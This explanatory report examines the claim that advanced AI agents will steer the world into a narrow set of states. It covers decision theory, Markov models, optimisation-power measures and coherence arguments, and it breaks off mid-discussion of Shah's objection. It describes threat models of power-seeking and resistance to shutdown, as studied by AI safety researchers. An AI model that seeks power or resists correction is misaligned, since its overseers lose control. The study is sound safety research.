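# Preferences over trajectories and the claim that advanced agents will steer the future into a small set of states

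## What the claim says, and what an agent's preferences can be about

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rest on the prediction that a sufficiently capable agent will bring the world into a small set of states and keep it there. This report calls that prediction the narrow-outcome claim. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, whether a person, a chess program or a future AI system. If people would not have chosen those states, and the agent is good at keeping the world in them, people lose the ability to change course. Critics reply that the prediction assumes the agent cares only about how things end up. An agent that also cares how things happen might behave differently. Both sides take their terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical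 rewards, and much of the dispute depends on what those terms mean.

### A room at 20 degrees

Suppose someone tells an agent to keep a room at 20 degrees, and the room is now at 14. To "bring about" the target, the agent has to get the room into one narrow band out of all the temperatures it could have that evening. An agent that did only this could switch itself off once the room reached 20 degrees. To "keep" the room there, the agent has to notice and counteract disturbances for the rest of the evening, such as a window blowing open, the night turning cold, or a fuse going. "Keep" also involves people, because for an agent that tracks only the temperature, a guest who turns down the dial is the same sort of disturbance as the open window.

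Under the narrow-outcome claim, the agent first reaches the favoured states and then maintains them. Computer scientists have standard names for these two kinds of goal. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in some final state, and a maintenance goal as one that must be true in all visited states. The textbook's delivery robot has both kinds. It should bring Sam a coffee and a banana, and it should not make a mess or hurt anyone on the way.

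An ordinary thermostat does this weakly. Poole and Mackworth describe one with six states, in which the device is either off or heating and the room is cold, comfortable or hot. "Comfortable" picks out two of the six. *Optimization*, a short glossary from the agent-theory group Dovetail, defines optimization more generally as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space. With a probability measure on that space, one can express the change in bits. But rewiring can make the thermostat fail. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that the colder the room gets, the more the device cools it. An agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need a model of which mechanism does what. The narrow-outcome claim is about these more capable agents, which keep to their target through changes that nobody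 planned for.

### States, trajectories and policies

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. Poole and Mackworth include the agent's own internal condition in it, which is why their thermostat has six states and not three. A trajectory, or history, is the sequence of states, or of observations and actions, from start to finish. Levine uses "history" for what the agent has seen and done so far, and "trajectory" for the full record, including hidden states. The difference matters when the agent cannot see everything. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it could be in.

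The usual model combining these is the Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines it by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition rule T for how the state changes, a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards, and a starting state. If the agent gets only noisy observations of the state, the process is partially observable.

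Fix a policy π and a transition rule, and every trajectory has a probability. In the simple case where the agent sees the state, the probability of a trajectory τ from a given start s₁ is

π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

with one factor for each choice and one for each response of the world. To choose a policy is therefore to choose a probability distribution over trajectories. Michael Bowling and colleagues build on this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), where they take a goal to be a preference relation on distributions over finite histories. A preference, in this sense, is just a ranking: the agent finds one thing at least as good as another.

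A utility function represents the ranking by assigning a number to each outcome, so that the agent's choices maximise that number, or its average under uncertainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem guarantees such a function for any preferences that meet four consistency conditions. Levine states the theorem and gives the set of trajectories as an example of what the "outcomes" might be. The mathematics works equally well for states and for histories, so whoever applies the theorem has to choose between them.

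### Four things a utility function can score

The simplest choice is to score only the final state, u(s_N), which in the room example is the room at midnight. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) gives a typical definition along these lines, a function that assigns a number to each state.

One can instead add up a score for every state along the way, R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_N), usually with the later terms discounted. A room that stayed at 20°C all evening then scores higher than one that reached 20°C only at midnight. Levine gives a similar sum from active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes a creature's goal as a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. Adding up log g over the observations it does receive gives a utility of the same additive form. If g puts almost all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C, the creature puts on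 a coat when it gets cold. The theory also has a separate term for information gained, which places value on what the creature learns and not on how the world is.

The score at each step, R(s, a), can depend on the action as well as the state. The agent can then lose points for burning gas or for lying to the tenant, even if the lie leaves no trace in any later state.

The most general kind of preference assigns a number, u(τ), to the whole history, and this number need not split into separate scores for each step. "Warm the room, but only after asking" is an example, because whether switching on the heater counts for or against the agent depends on whether it asked first.

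Each of the narrower forms is a special case of this last one. A sum of state-and-action scores is one way to compute a number from a history. If those scores ignore the action, the sum depends only on states, and if every score before the last step is also zero, it depends only on the final state. Preferences over future states are thus one kind of preference over trajectories, so the common phrase "states versus trajectories" is misleading. The contrast is between preferences about states only and all other preferences. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had this problem with *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). His first version used "preferences over trajectories" throughout, but readers misunderstood him, so he changed the wording to "any other kind of preference".

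A preference about a sum over states at different times may or may not count as a preference purely over future states. Byrnes asks whether the decision depends on the world after the course of action is finished, and more centrally long after. In a later exchange with a commenter, he added that an agent may care about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 and still have preferences purely over future states, provided that dates during the course of action play no big role. By that test, wanting the room to be at 20 degrees for the next ten years is a preference over future states, but caring about the temperature while the heater is warming up is not.

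### Eight histories and three endings

We can count the difference in a small example. A well-insulated room starts at 18 degrees. At each of three steps, the agent either heats (H), which raises the temperature by one degree up to a cut-out at 20, or waits (W), which changes nothing. Two actions at each of three steps give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 action histories.

| Actions | Temperature after each step | Utility A | Utility B |
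|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 19, 20, 20 | 10 | 7 |
| HHW | 19, 20, 20 | 10 | 7 |
| HWH | 19, 19, 20 | 10 | 7 |
| WHH | 18, 19, 20 | 10 | 10 |
| HWW | 19, 19, 19 | 5 | 2 |
| WHW | 18, 19, 19 | 5 | 5 |
| WWH | 18, 18, 19 | 5 | 5 |
| WWW | 18, 18, 18 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the eight histories end at 20, three at 19 and one at 18. With ten steps there would be 1,024 histories but still only three final temperatures, so a utility function on final temperatures could distinguish at most three cases, while one on histories could distinguish all 1,024. A sum over temperatures falls in between. It can separate WHH from HWH, because the room warms up at different times, but it cannot separate HHH from HHW, which have the same temperatures at every step and differ only in whether the agent ran the heater against the cut-out at the end.

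Utility A depends only on the final temperature: 10 for 20 degrees, 5 for 19, and 0 for 18. Utility B uses the same numbers but subtracts 3 if the heater runs in the first step, because the tenant should have that step to object. Under both utilities, every history that ends at 20 beats every history that ends at 19, and those beat the one that ends at 18. The utilities differ in how they rank histories with the same ending. An agent with utility A has no reason to prefer any of the top four rows over the others, while an agent with utility B has a single best history, WHH. Someone who read the thermometer afterwards would find 20 degrees in both cases and could not tell the agents apart.

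Agent B can wait without losing anything here only because there is a step to spare. Suppose there are two steps instead of three and the deduction is 6. Agent A heats twice and ends at 20. For agent B, that history is now worth 10 − 6 = 4, while waiting and then heating is worth 5, so agent B ends at 19. How much a preference about the path changes the final state depends on how heavily the agent weighs that preference and on what other paths are available.

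Some preferences over paths cannot be expressed as step-by-step scores. For example, an agent that prefers never to take the same action twice in a row ranks HWH above HWW, and WHW above WHH. After both HW and WH, the room is at 19 with one step left. A reward that depends only on the present state and action gives each action the same score in both situations, so if it ranks HWH above HWW, it also ranks WHH above WHW, which contradicts the agent's preference. Abel and colleagues proved more generally that some environments have trajectory orderings that no reward on states, state–action pairs or state–action–state triples can reproduce. They study such orderings because a designer may want to specify both a goal and how an agent satisfies it, for instance by reaching it safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

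The count of three endings depends on how much of the past the model includes in the state. If the heater keeps a log of every step, and the log is part of the room's state, the eight histories end in eight different states. A utility function on final states could then express anything that a utility function on histories can. The real world contains many such traces of the past, including people's memories of what an agent did. The claim that an agent cares only about states is therefore not very informative until someone specifies which features of the state affect the score. In the room example, only the temperature affects the score, so the log is irrelevant.

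### The argument about AI as a chain

With these definitions the argument from capable AI to danger comes out as four links:

1. A capable agent behaves as if it maximises some utility function.
2. That utility function concerns future states of the world.
3. Few of the states within the agent's reach score highest.
4. Reaching those states and holding the world in them conflicts with human control.

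Coherence arguments provide most of the support for the first link. They hold that an agent whose choices violate the axioms of expected utility will lose something it values. Levine adds that competition may weed out agents that others can exploit this way, and that reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with an explicit numerical objective from the start. The third link concerns a small set of states among all possible states of the world, like the 20-degree band among all possible temperatures. The fourth link rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad states the version about power, which is that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and hence pursue it. Resistance to shutdown is the case that writers on AI safety raise most directly.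 Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to prevent it by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument similarly, though she does not endorse every step. Her version links consistent choice to danger through the term "goal-directed", which she defines as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". She writes that a goal-directed and very competent AI system will probably be better than people at attaining its goals, so a mismatch between its goals and theirs is a serious risk.

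The second link is the one in dispute. Without it, the first constrains very little. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes in passing that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to trajectories or action histories. In the room, if we give the history in any one row of the table a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, an agent that produces that history is a perfect maximiser. The favoured history might be WWW, in which the agent never touches the heater. The target is still narrow, a single history out of eight, but reaching it doesn't require the agent to gather resources or keep the tenant away from the dial. The third and fourth links depend on the second because it specifies what kind of target the agent has.

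People who accept the second link mean different things by it. It could be a claim about every possible capable agent, about most of those that developers are likely to build, or only about agents produced by certain kinds of training. It could mean that the agent cares only about future states, or that it cares about them a lot. Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful future AI to act on preferences about the distant future, but that the same agent can have other preferences too. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he lists "consequentialist preferences", his term for preferences over future states, as one of three points on which he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic about making AI safe. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never held that AI systems can have goals only about the distant future. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*,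 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks safety does not require building AI systems with long-term consequentialist motivations that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, especially at the intermediate levels of capability that he considers most important.

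## Intelligence described as hitting a small target, 2008 to 2021

The third link in the chain, that few states score highest, goes back to a way of measuring intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008. He began with how rare good outcomes are, using the example of a Toyota Corolla in his blog post *Optimization* (2008). The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them gives a vehicle of any kind. Nearly all the ways to shuffle the parts of the air conditioner give a car without air conditioning. Whoever builds a working car has found a tiny target in a huge space of possible arrangements. A chess player does something similar in picking one of the few winning moves among the many legal ones.

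### Optimisation power in bits

Later that year, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this into a number. The calculation needs a preference ranking over outcomes and some way to measure how many outcomes there are. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

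Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes with no ties, and the agent gets the third best. Three outcomes are at least as good, including the one achieved, so the fraction is 3/1,024 and the score is 10 − log₂ 3, or about 8.4 bits. The best outcome would have scored 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit, and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the score uses the probability of getting an outcome at least as good without optimisation, instead of the fraction.

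The target is larger when several outcomes are equally preferred. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) uses the example of three coin flips and a preference for more heads. Three heads is one of eight possible results, so it scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight results have at least two heads.

Suppose the outcomes are the eight action histories of the heated room, and both agents wait once and then heat twice (WHH). Agent A cares only about the final temperature, so this history ties with three others for best, and A scores 1 bit. Agent B also cares about the path and ranks this history above all the others, so B scores 3 bits. Both agents acted the same way, but by this measure B hit the smaller target. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent cares only about the final state.

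Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about endings, because he wanted to use the concept to make predictions. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can much more easily predict that it will win than predict its moves or the final position. He thinks describing a system as optimising is useful in just these cases, where an observer can't follow the intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. As a commenter on the companion post *Aiming at the Target* (2008) noted, though, the rules of chess and Go refer to earlier positions, so the full state of a game has to include its history as well as the current position.

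A ranking of states also doesn't determine how to score a whole trajectory. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking provides no scores to add up across steps. One can only pick a quantile, such as the median state along the trajectory, and the choice of quantile is another free parameter.

In the comments on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the score, like utility functions, has the problem that any behaviour fits some preference. Yudkowsky answered with a test based on message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than the length of the statement. If a coin gives a random-looking string of 30 results, claiming that a mind wanted exactly that string doesn't make the total description any shorter. If the coin always lands heads, "it always lands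 heads" is already short enough without mentioning a mind. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later built a formal measure on a similar idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Under this measure, behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this utility function" predicts it well.

Other readers complained that the score ignores effort. A search through every possibility would get the top score however long it took. Yudkowsky accepted that power and intelligence differ, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so that using more resources to get the same result counts as less intelligent. But the narrow-outcome claim depends on power, because an agent can reach a small target even if it wastes resources.

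### Flint's target set, and staying in it

Yudkowsky's score applies to a single outcome, so an outcome reached by luck can score as highly as one reached by skill, and the score implies nothing about what happens afterwards. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defined an optimising system by how it behaves over time. Such a system tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances.

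His simplest example is a ball in a valley. The target set is the bottom, and the basin is the surrounding slopes. If someone nudges the ball up the side, it rolls back. In another example, a robot has the goal of moving a vase to a certain place. The vase can start in many places, and if someone carries it off halfway through, the robot goes and gets it. This recovery from disturbance is what "keep" refers to in the narrow-outcome claim.

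The definition covers things that nobody would call intelligent. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimisers, though it treats agents as the more interesting cases. An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into, like the ball at the bottom of the valley. Dovetail also discusses a bottle cap, which confines water to a small region without optimising anything. Flint's test separates the cap from the robot because it requires a system to reach a narrow range of outcomes from outside that range, and spilled water doesn't return to the bottle.

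Flint also asks how easily one could change the target. A few small changes to the robot's memory would make it take the vase somewhere else, but changing where the ball ends up would require a different valley.

Whether "keep" implies conflict with people depends on which disturbances the system can withstand. The vase robot might fetch the vase every time a child moves it and still stop when someone pulls the plug. It would be an optimising system with respect to the first disturbance but not the second. The fourth link in the argument about AI depends on the system also withstanding people's attempts to correct it, and Flint's definition doesn't settle whether a capable agent would do so. The definition also places the target in the space of configurations, so a rule such as "ask before heating" can be a target only if the configuration includes a record of the asking.

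"Keep" also does not have to mean forever. Dovetail notes that optimisation can only be temporary in an ergodic system, where every trajectory eventually spreads out over the whole state space.

### Utility as a code

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connected these accounts of intelligence as hitting a small target to expected utility. His result uses the idea from information theory that a good code gives short descriptions to common things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model assigns a state x the probability P(x), the best code for that model describes x in −log₂ P(x) bits. Wentworth chooses the model so that states with high utility have short descriptions.

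Take a finite set of states with utilities u(x), and pick any positive number α. Define a model P₂ by

P₂(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(α·u(x)) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for P₂ then describes x in log₂ Z − α·u(x) bits. If the agent's actions lead to states with probabilities P₁(x), the average description length is

L = log₂ Z − α × (expected utility under P₁)

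Z and α are constants, so maximising expected utility minimises L. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also makes the world as easy as possible to describe in a code that gives shorter descriptions to outcomes the agent prefers.

Standard information theory splits L into two parts:

L = H(P₁) + D(P₁ ‖ P₂)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the outcomes are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how many extra bits it costs to use a code designed for P₂ when the outcomes actually follow P₁. (Leon Lang, who reviewed the post, noted that Wentworth had left out two minus signs and probably written the divergence in the wrong order. The version here corrects both.)

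A maximiser can increase the spread of outcomes, because it minimises the sum of H and D, and H can rise if D falls by more. For example, if 18, 19 and 20 degrees in the room have utilities 0, 1 and 2, which are agent A's numbers divided by five, and α is 1, then Z = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the three temperatures take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits to describe.

| Final temperature | L | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
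| 18 for certain | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| 18, 19 or 20, equally likely | 1.81 | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| 19 or 20, equally likely | 1.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 20 for certain | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Suppose the room will stay at 18 if the agent does nothing, and the only heater will bring it to 19 or 20 with equal probability. Switching on the heater lowers the description length from 2.81 to 1.31 bits, which makes the future better by the agent's own standard, but it also raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit, which makes the future less predictable.

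With a perfect heater, the agent would choose the bottom row. A commenter pointed out more generally that an agent free to impose any distribution would put all the probability on its favourite state, which gives zero entropy. Wentworth agreed and added that the divergence determines which state that is. But if several states tie for the top, the agent has no reason to prefer getting one of them for certain over any mixture of them.

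Two features of the proof limit what we can conclude from it about small targets. First, α can be chosen freely. In the room example, the model puts 57% of its probability on 20 degrees when α is 1 and 99.9% when α is 10, although the agent's preferences are the same, so how concentrated the model looks depends partly on convention. Second, the proof, like the expected utility theorem, works just as well for histories. By the same argument, agent B makes its history easy to describe in a code that favours waiting first.

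The proof also assumes a finite world. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments how it could handle an agent that always wants more paperclips, since utility then has no upper limit but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before the agent acts, so the agent can shorten the description by more. In the infinite case, Wentworth compares description lengths with one another instead of using their absolute values.

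Thomas Kwa explained in a comment that Wentworth wanted to use this framework to show that any system that steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Wentworth had not proved this, and Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof. A proof would not establish the narrow-outcome claim, that capable systems produce narrow outcomes, because the theorem assumes that the system produces them.

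### What "small" depends on

In all three accounts, the target is small compared with something else, and that comparison depends on what one counts. The air molecules in a sealed room have far more possible arrangements at 20 degrees than at 14, so by that count, heating the room moves it into a larger set of states. Yudkowsky was aware of this, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents an agent from reducing the total entropy of the world, and an agent that makes some variables more ordered must therefore make others less ordered. In his example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved, and an agent that sets it without knowing its position must release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The future becomes narrower only in the variables that the agent cares about, which don't include the state of the photon.

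The switch also shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of an agent's effect on everything else. If both positions are equally likely, getting the right one takes one bit of optimisation. An agent scores one bit whether it flips the switch and leaves or builds a fortress around the switch.

How small a target is also depends on what would have happened without the agent. Keeping the room at 20 degrees scores 0.3 bits if it would have been at that temperature on four evenings out of five anyway, but 10 bits if that would have happened on only one evening in a thousand. Altair gives the example of a rocket returning samples from another planet. One could compare its landing on Earth with a random location in the space between the planets, or only with the places it has enough fuel to reach, and the more one already knows about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is. MacDermott's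 *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) asks whether optimisation could have a universal scale, as information has had since Claude Shannon's work. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), found that several natural requirements for such a scale can't all hold at once.

A maximiser's target can be large even when the way of counting states and the default are fixed. A commenter called localdeity gave Wentworth the example of a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes 2⁹⁸ of its 2¹⁰⁰ states and likes all the others equally. If the agent maximises its utility perfectly, it still rules out only a quarter of the states, and describing which of the remaining states the world is in takes 99.58 bits.

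Wentworth replied that this is a feature of the theory. Such an agent is easy to satisfy, and other agents give up very little to satisfy it. His reply is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means that the third link doesn't follow from utility maximisation without a further premise about the agent's preferences.

An agent might also value variety. Another commenter, Sonata Green, imagined an agent that wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible to keep pigeons in. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so the walls this agent likes best are the most varied ones. Wentworth answered that one can give the plain walls even longer descriptions. The theorem then holds, but the preferred walls still outnumber the plain ones, and they are "compressed" only because the code was designed to give them shorter descriptions.

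Whether optimisation narrows the range of outcomes also depends on which part of the world one is describing. A third commenter, tailcalled, considered a programmer who speeds up a slow algorithm on a server, which frees the machine for other tasks and makes its activity more varied. Wentworth replied that the programmer is optimising the running time, which does fall within a narrower range. This is a good answer, but the rest of the machine can still vary, and the same could be true of the rest of the world around a capable AI.

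### What happens to everything else

If an agent pushes one feature of the world into a narrow range, the effect on other features depends on how they are connected to it. Suppose a house has ten units of fuel, and each unit can warm either the living room or the water tank by one degree. An agent that wants the living room as hot as possible puts all ten units there and leaves the tank cold. An agent that only wants to raise the room from 14 to 20 degrees needs six units and has no preference about the other four. Neither agent has any reason to repaint the walls, since their colour doesn't affect the temperature.

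Wentworth described this kind of connection in his exchange with localdeity, who had asked about ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the top row narrows the possible positions of the rocks by the same amount as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Wentworth said the difference matters because energy is limited and has many uses, so energy spent on the rocks can't be used elsewhere. Limited resources connect a narrow goal to the rest of the world, which is also why an agent might seek more resources than its goal seems to require. Localdeity was not convinced that the amount of narrowing corresponds to the energy required. Turning one huge die to a chosen face might take as much energy as turning a thousand small ones, yet the first fixes under 3 bits and the second about 2,585.

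Defenders of the narrow-outcome claim can answer the examples with large targets by pointing out that the target people care about is itself very small, so an agent can miss it even if the agent's own target is large. Localdeity conceded that most real utility functions are probably far more demanding than the one in the 100-bit example, and noted that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a person's atoms give a living person. Suppose people could live with 2²⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ states, and an agent is equally happy with 2⁹⁹ states, including those 2²⁰. If the agent ends up in one of its acceptable states at random, the chance that people can live with that state is 1 in 2⁷⁹.

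That calculation depends on the assumption that the agent lands at random. An agent that is easy to satisfy may need to change little or nothing, which would leave the world close to how people had it. The assumption is more plausible for an agent whose goal leads it to rearrange a great deal of matter for reasons unrelated to people. How much an agent rearranges depends on what it wants and what it is willing to do along the way, neither of which is determined by the size of its target or its skill at hitting it.

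## Whether consistent choice implies aiming at outcomes, 2015 to 2018

The size of an agent's target doesn't determine what the agent wants, so people who expect capable AI to steer the world have also looked for support in the theory of rational choice. They reason that a capable agent won't make choices that a trader could exploit, that an agent nobody can exploit maximises some utility function, and that such an agent pushes the world towards the states it scores highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the first two steps in a well-known 2017 essay for Arbital, a website of tutorials. The main objection came in 2018, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the last step doesn't follow, because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function.

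### Four conditions and a formula

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind this argument in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome in some set a probability, for example a 50% chance that a room will be at 20 degrees tonight and a 50% chance that it will be at 18. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

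- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance p of L to the same chance p of M, when in both cases it gets N otherwise. This holds for any N and any p above zero.

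If the preferences meet all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … ≥ q₁u(o₁) + q₂u(o₂) + …

Here p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the outcomes under L, and q₁, q₂, … are their probabilities under M. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by this formula meets the four conditions.

Continuity provides a way to find the utilities. Suppose an agent likes a final temperature of 20 degrees best and 18 least, and we give these the utilities 10 and 0. The utility of 19 degrees then depends on which gamble between 20 and 18 the agent finds exactly as good as 19 for certain. If it is a fair coin toss, 19 gets a utility of 5, and the utilities match those of agent A in the room example. If the agent would need an 80% chance of 20 degrees, 19 gets a utility of 8. The zero point and the unit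 are arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the agent's choices.

Completeness is the most doubted axiom in the debate about AI. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the common claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid making itself worse off.

None of the four conditions restricts what an outcome is, so an outcome can be a state or a history. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* thinks that, strictly speaking, people's preferences are always about complete histories of the universe. We can describe a bet as having just two outcomes, winning $10 or losing $5, because a person's wish for more money usually doesn't depend on what else is happening. On this view, leaving the path out of an outcome is a convenient approximation that works only when the agent doesn't care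 about the path.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem gives no reason why an agent should meet the conditions. Coherence arguments, such as those in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, are meant to supply one by showing that each kind of inconsistency has its own penalty.

The simplest penalty is for cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion's utility would have to be higher than itself. The customer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free, and the customer accepts each time. The customer is back to mushroom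 and has one cent less. A seller who charged a cent for every swap would make three cents a round until the customer ran out of money.

The customer has followed what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, in this case keeping the mushroom slice and the cent, would have done strictly better. The argument doesn't favour any particular topping. Three toppings can be ranked without ties in six ways, and a customer with any of those rankings would avoid this loss.

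A customer who thinks ahead can escape this trap. She knows she would swap onion for mushroom at the end, so accepting the onion means getting mushroom. She prefers the pineapple she already has, so she turns the onion down. If a refusal ends the dealing, she pays one cent, gets pineapple and is happier than when she started. But the seller can catch her with a different sequence of offers. Suppose she starts with onion and can pay a cent to end the dealing at once. If she refuses, the seller will offer pineapple, and if she refuses that too, mushroom. She knows she would accept the mushroom, and she prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she would take the pineapple when it was offered. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with pineapple. She prefers onion, even at the cost of a cent, so she pays for a slice she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

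Philosophers call such traps money pumps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) begins with a cycle like the one above and uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory.

Yudkowsky's money pump for independence uses a version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If a utility function fitted the first preference, we would have

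u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m) + 0.1 u($0)

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 u($0) gives

0.5 u($1m) + 0.5 u($0) > 0.45 u($5m) + 0.55 u($0)

which is the opposite of the second preference. To exploit someone with both preferences, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that is set to the certain million, and a coin that will decide whether the person gets to play at all. Before the toss, the person faces a 50% chance of $1 million, and pays a cent to change the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin allows the game to go ahead, the person now prefers the certain million and pays another cent to change the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have been cheaper however the coin landed.

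In a note, Yudkowsky presents these stories as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument about uncertain choices.

The argument assumes that losing the cent is bad because the customer would rather have more money than less. In another note, Yudkowsky suggests that readers who doubt this think of the cent as the time spent moving slices around, since an effective agent can usually turn time into something else it wants. This makes the argument more general, but it still leaves out the possibility that the customer enjoys the swapping, in which case the time isn't wasted.

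The same assumption is behind his example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. These trades were a mistake if Alice wants fruit, but if she likes haggling, the experience may be worth three apples to her.

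### From consistent choice to steering the world

With the missing steps filled in, the argument from rational choice to the narrow-outcome claim goes as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable agent doesn't give up things it values when it could easily avoid doing so, or at least people can't catch it doing so.
2. An agent whose choices violate the axioms does give up things it values.
3. So, as far as people can tell, the choices of a sufficiently capable agent satisfy the axioms.
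4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent chooses as if it maximised the average of some utility function.
5. That function scores future states of the world.
6. An agent that is good at maximising such a function brings the world into the states with the highest scores.

Yudkowsky limits the claim to what people can tell because perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. A powerful machine might still choose in circles where avoiding them is too hard, but people wouldn't notice those circles. So the argument is about how the machine will look from outside, and it doesn't require the machine to contain a utility function. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who tries to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, his choices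 fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a price.

The claim that the function scores future states doesn't follow from the steps before it. The essay introduces it through examples such as slices of pizza, fruit, money and lives saved, which are all things that somebody has or lacks after the choices are made. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* interprets the essay as saying that if an agent has preferences over future states, it should act like a maximiser of a utility function over future states. Read this way, the essay is correct but doesn't establish what kind of preferences an agent will have. Grace's reconstruction begins with "whatever things you care about", which also leaves open what kind of preferences those are.

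Shah thought many readers had taken the conclusion to be stronger than that. He later said it hardly mattered whether Yudkowsky had claimed that the theorem implies goal-directed agents, because the essay and a talk Yudkowsky gave on the same theme had left people believing that it does.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's objection extends the trick from the room example, where one history got a utility of 1 and the rest 0, to any policy in any environment. A complete history gets 1 if the agent did what the policy prescribes at every step, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy therefore gets the maximum utility, whatever else happens.

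The pizza customer who paid to trade in a circle also passes this test. Suppose her policy is to accept all three offers. A utility function can assign 1 to the history in which she loses a cent and ends up with her original slice, and 0 to the history in which she keeps both. Under this function, refusing the trades would have been the mistake. If nothing further is known about what an agent values, no behaviour violates the axioms, and the step from "not exploitable" to "satisfies the axioms" rules out no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the effects it actually has and 0 to any others.

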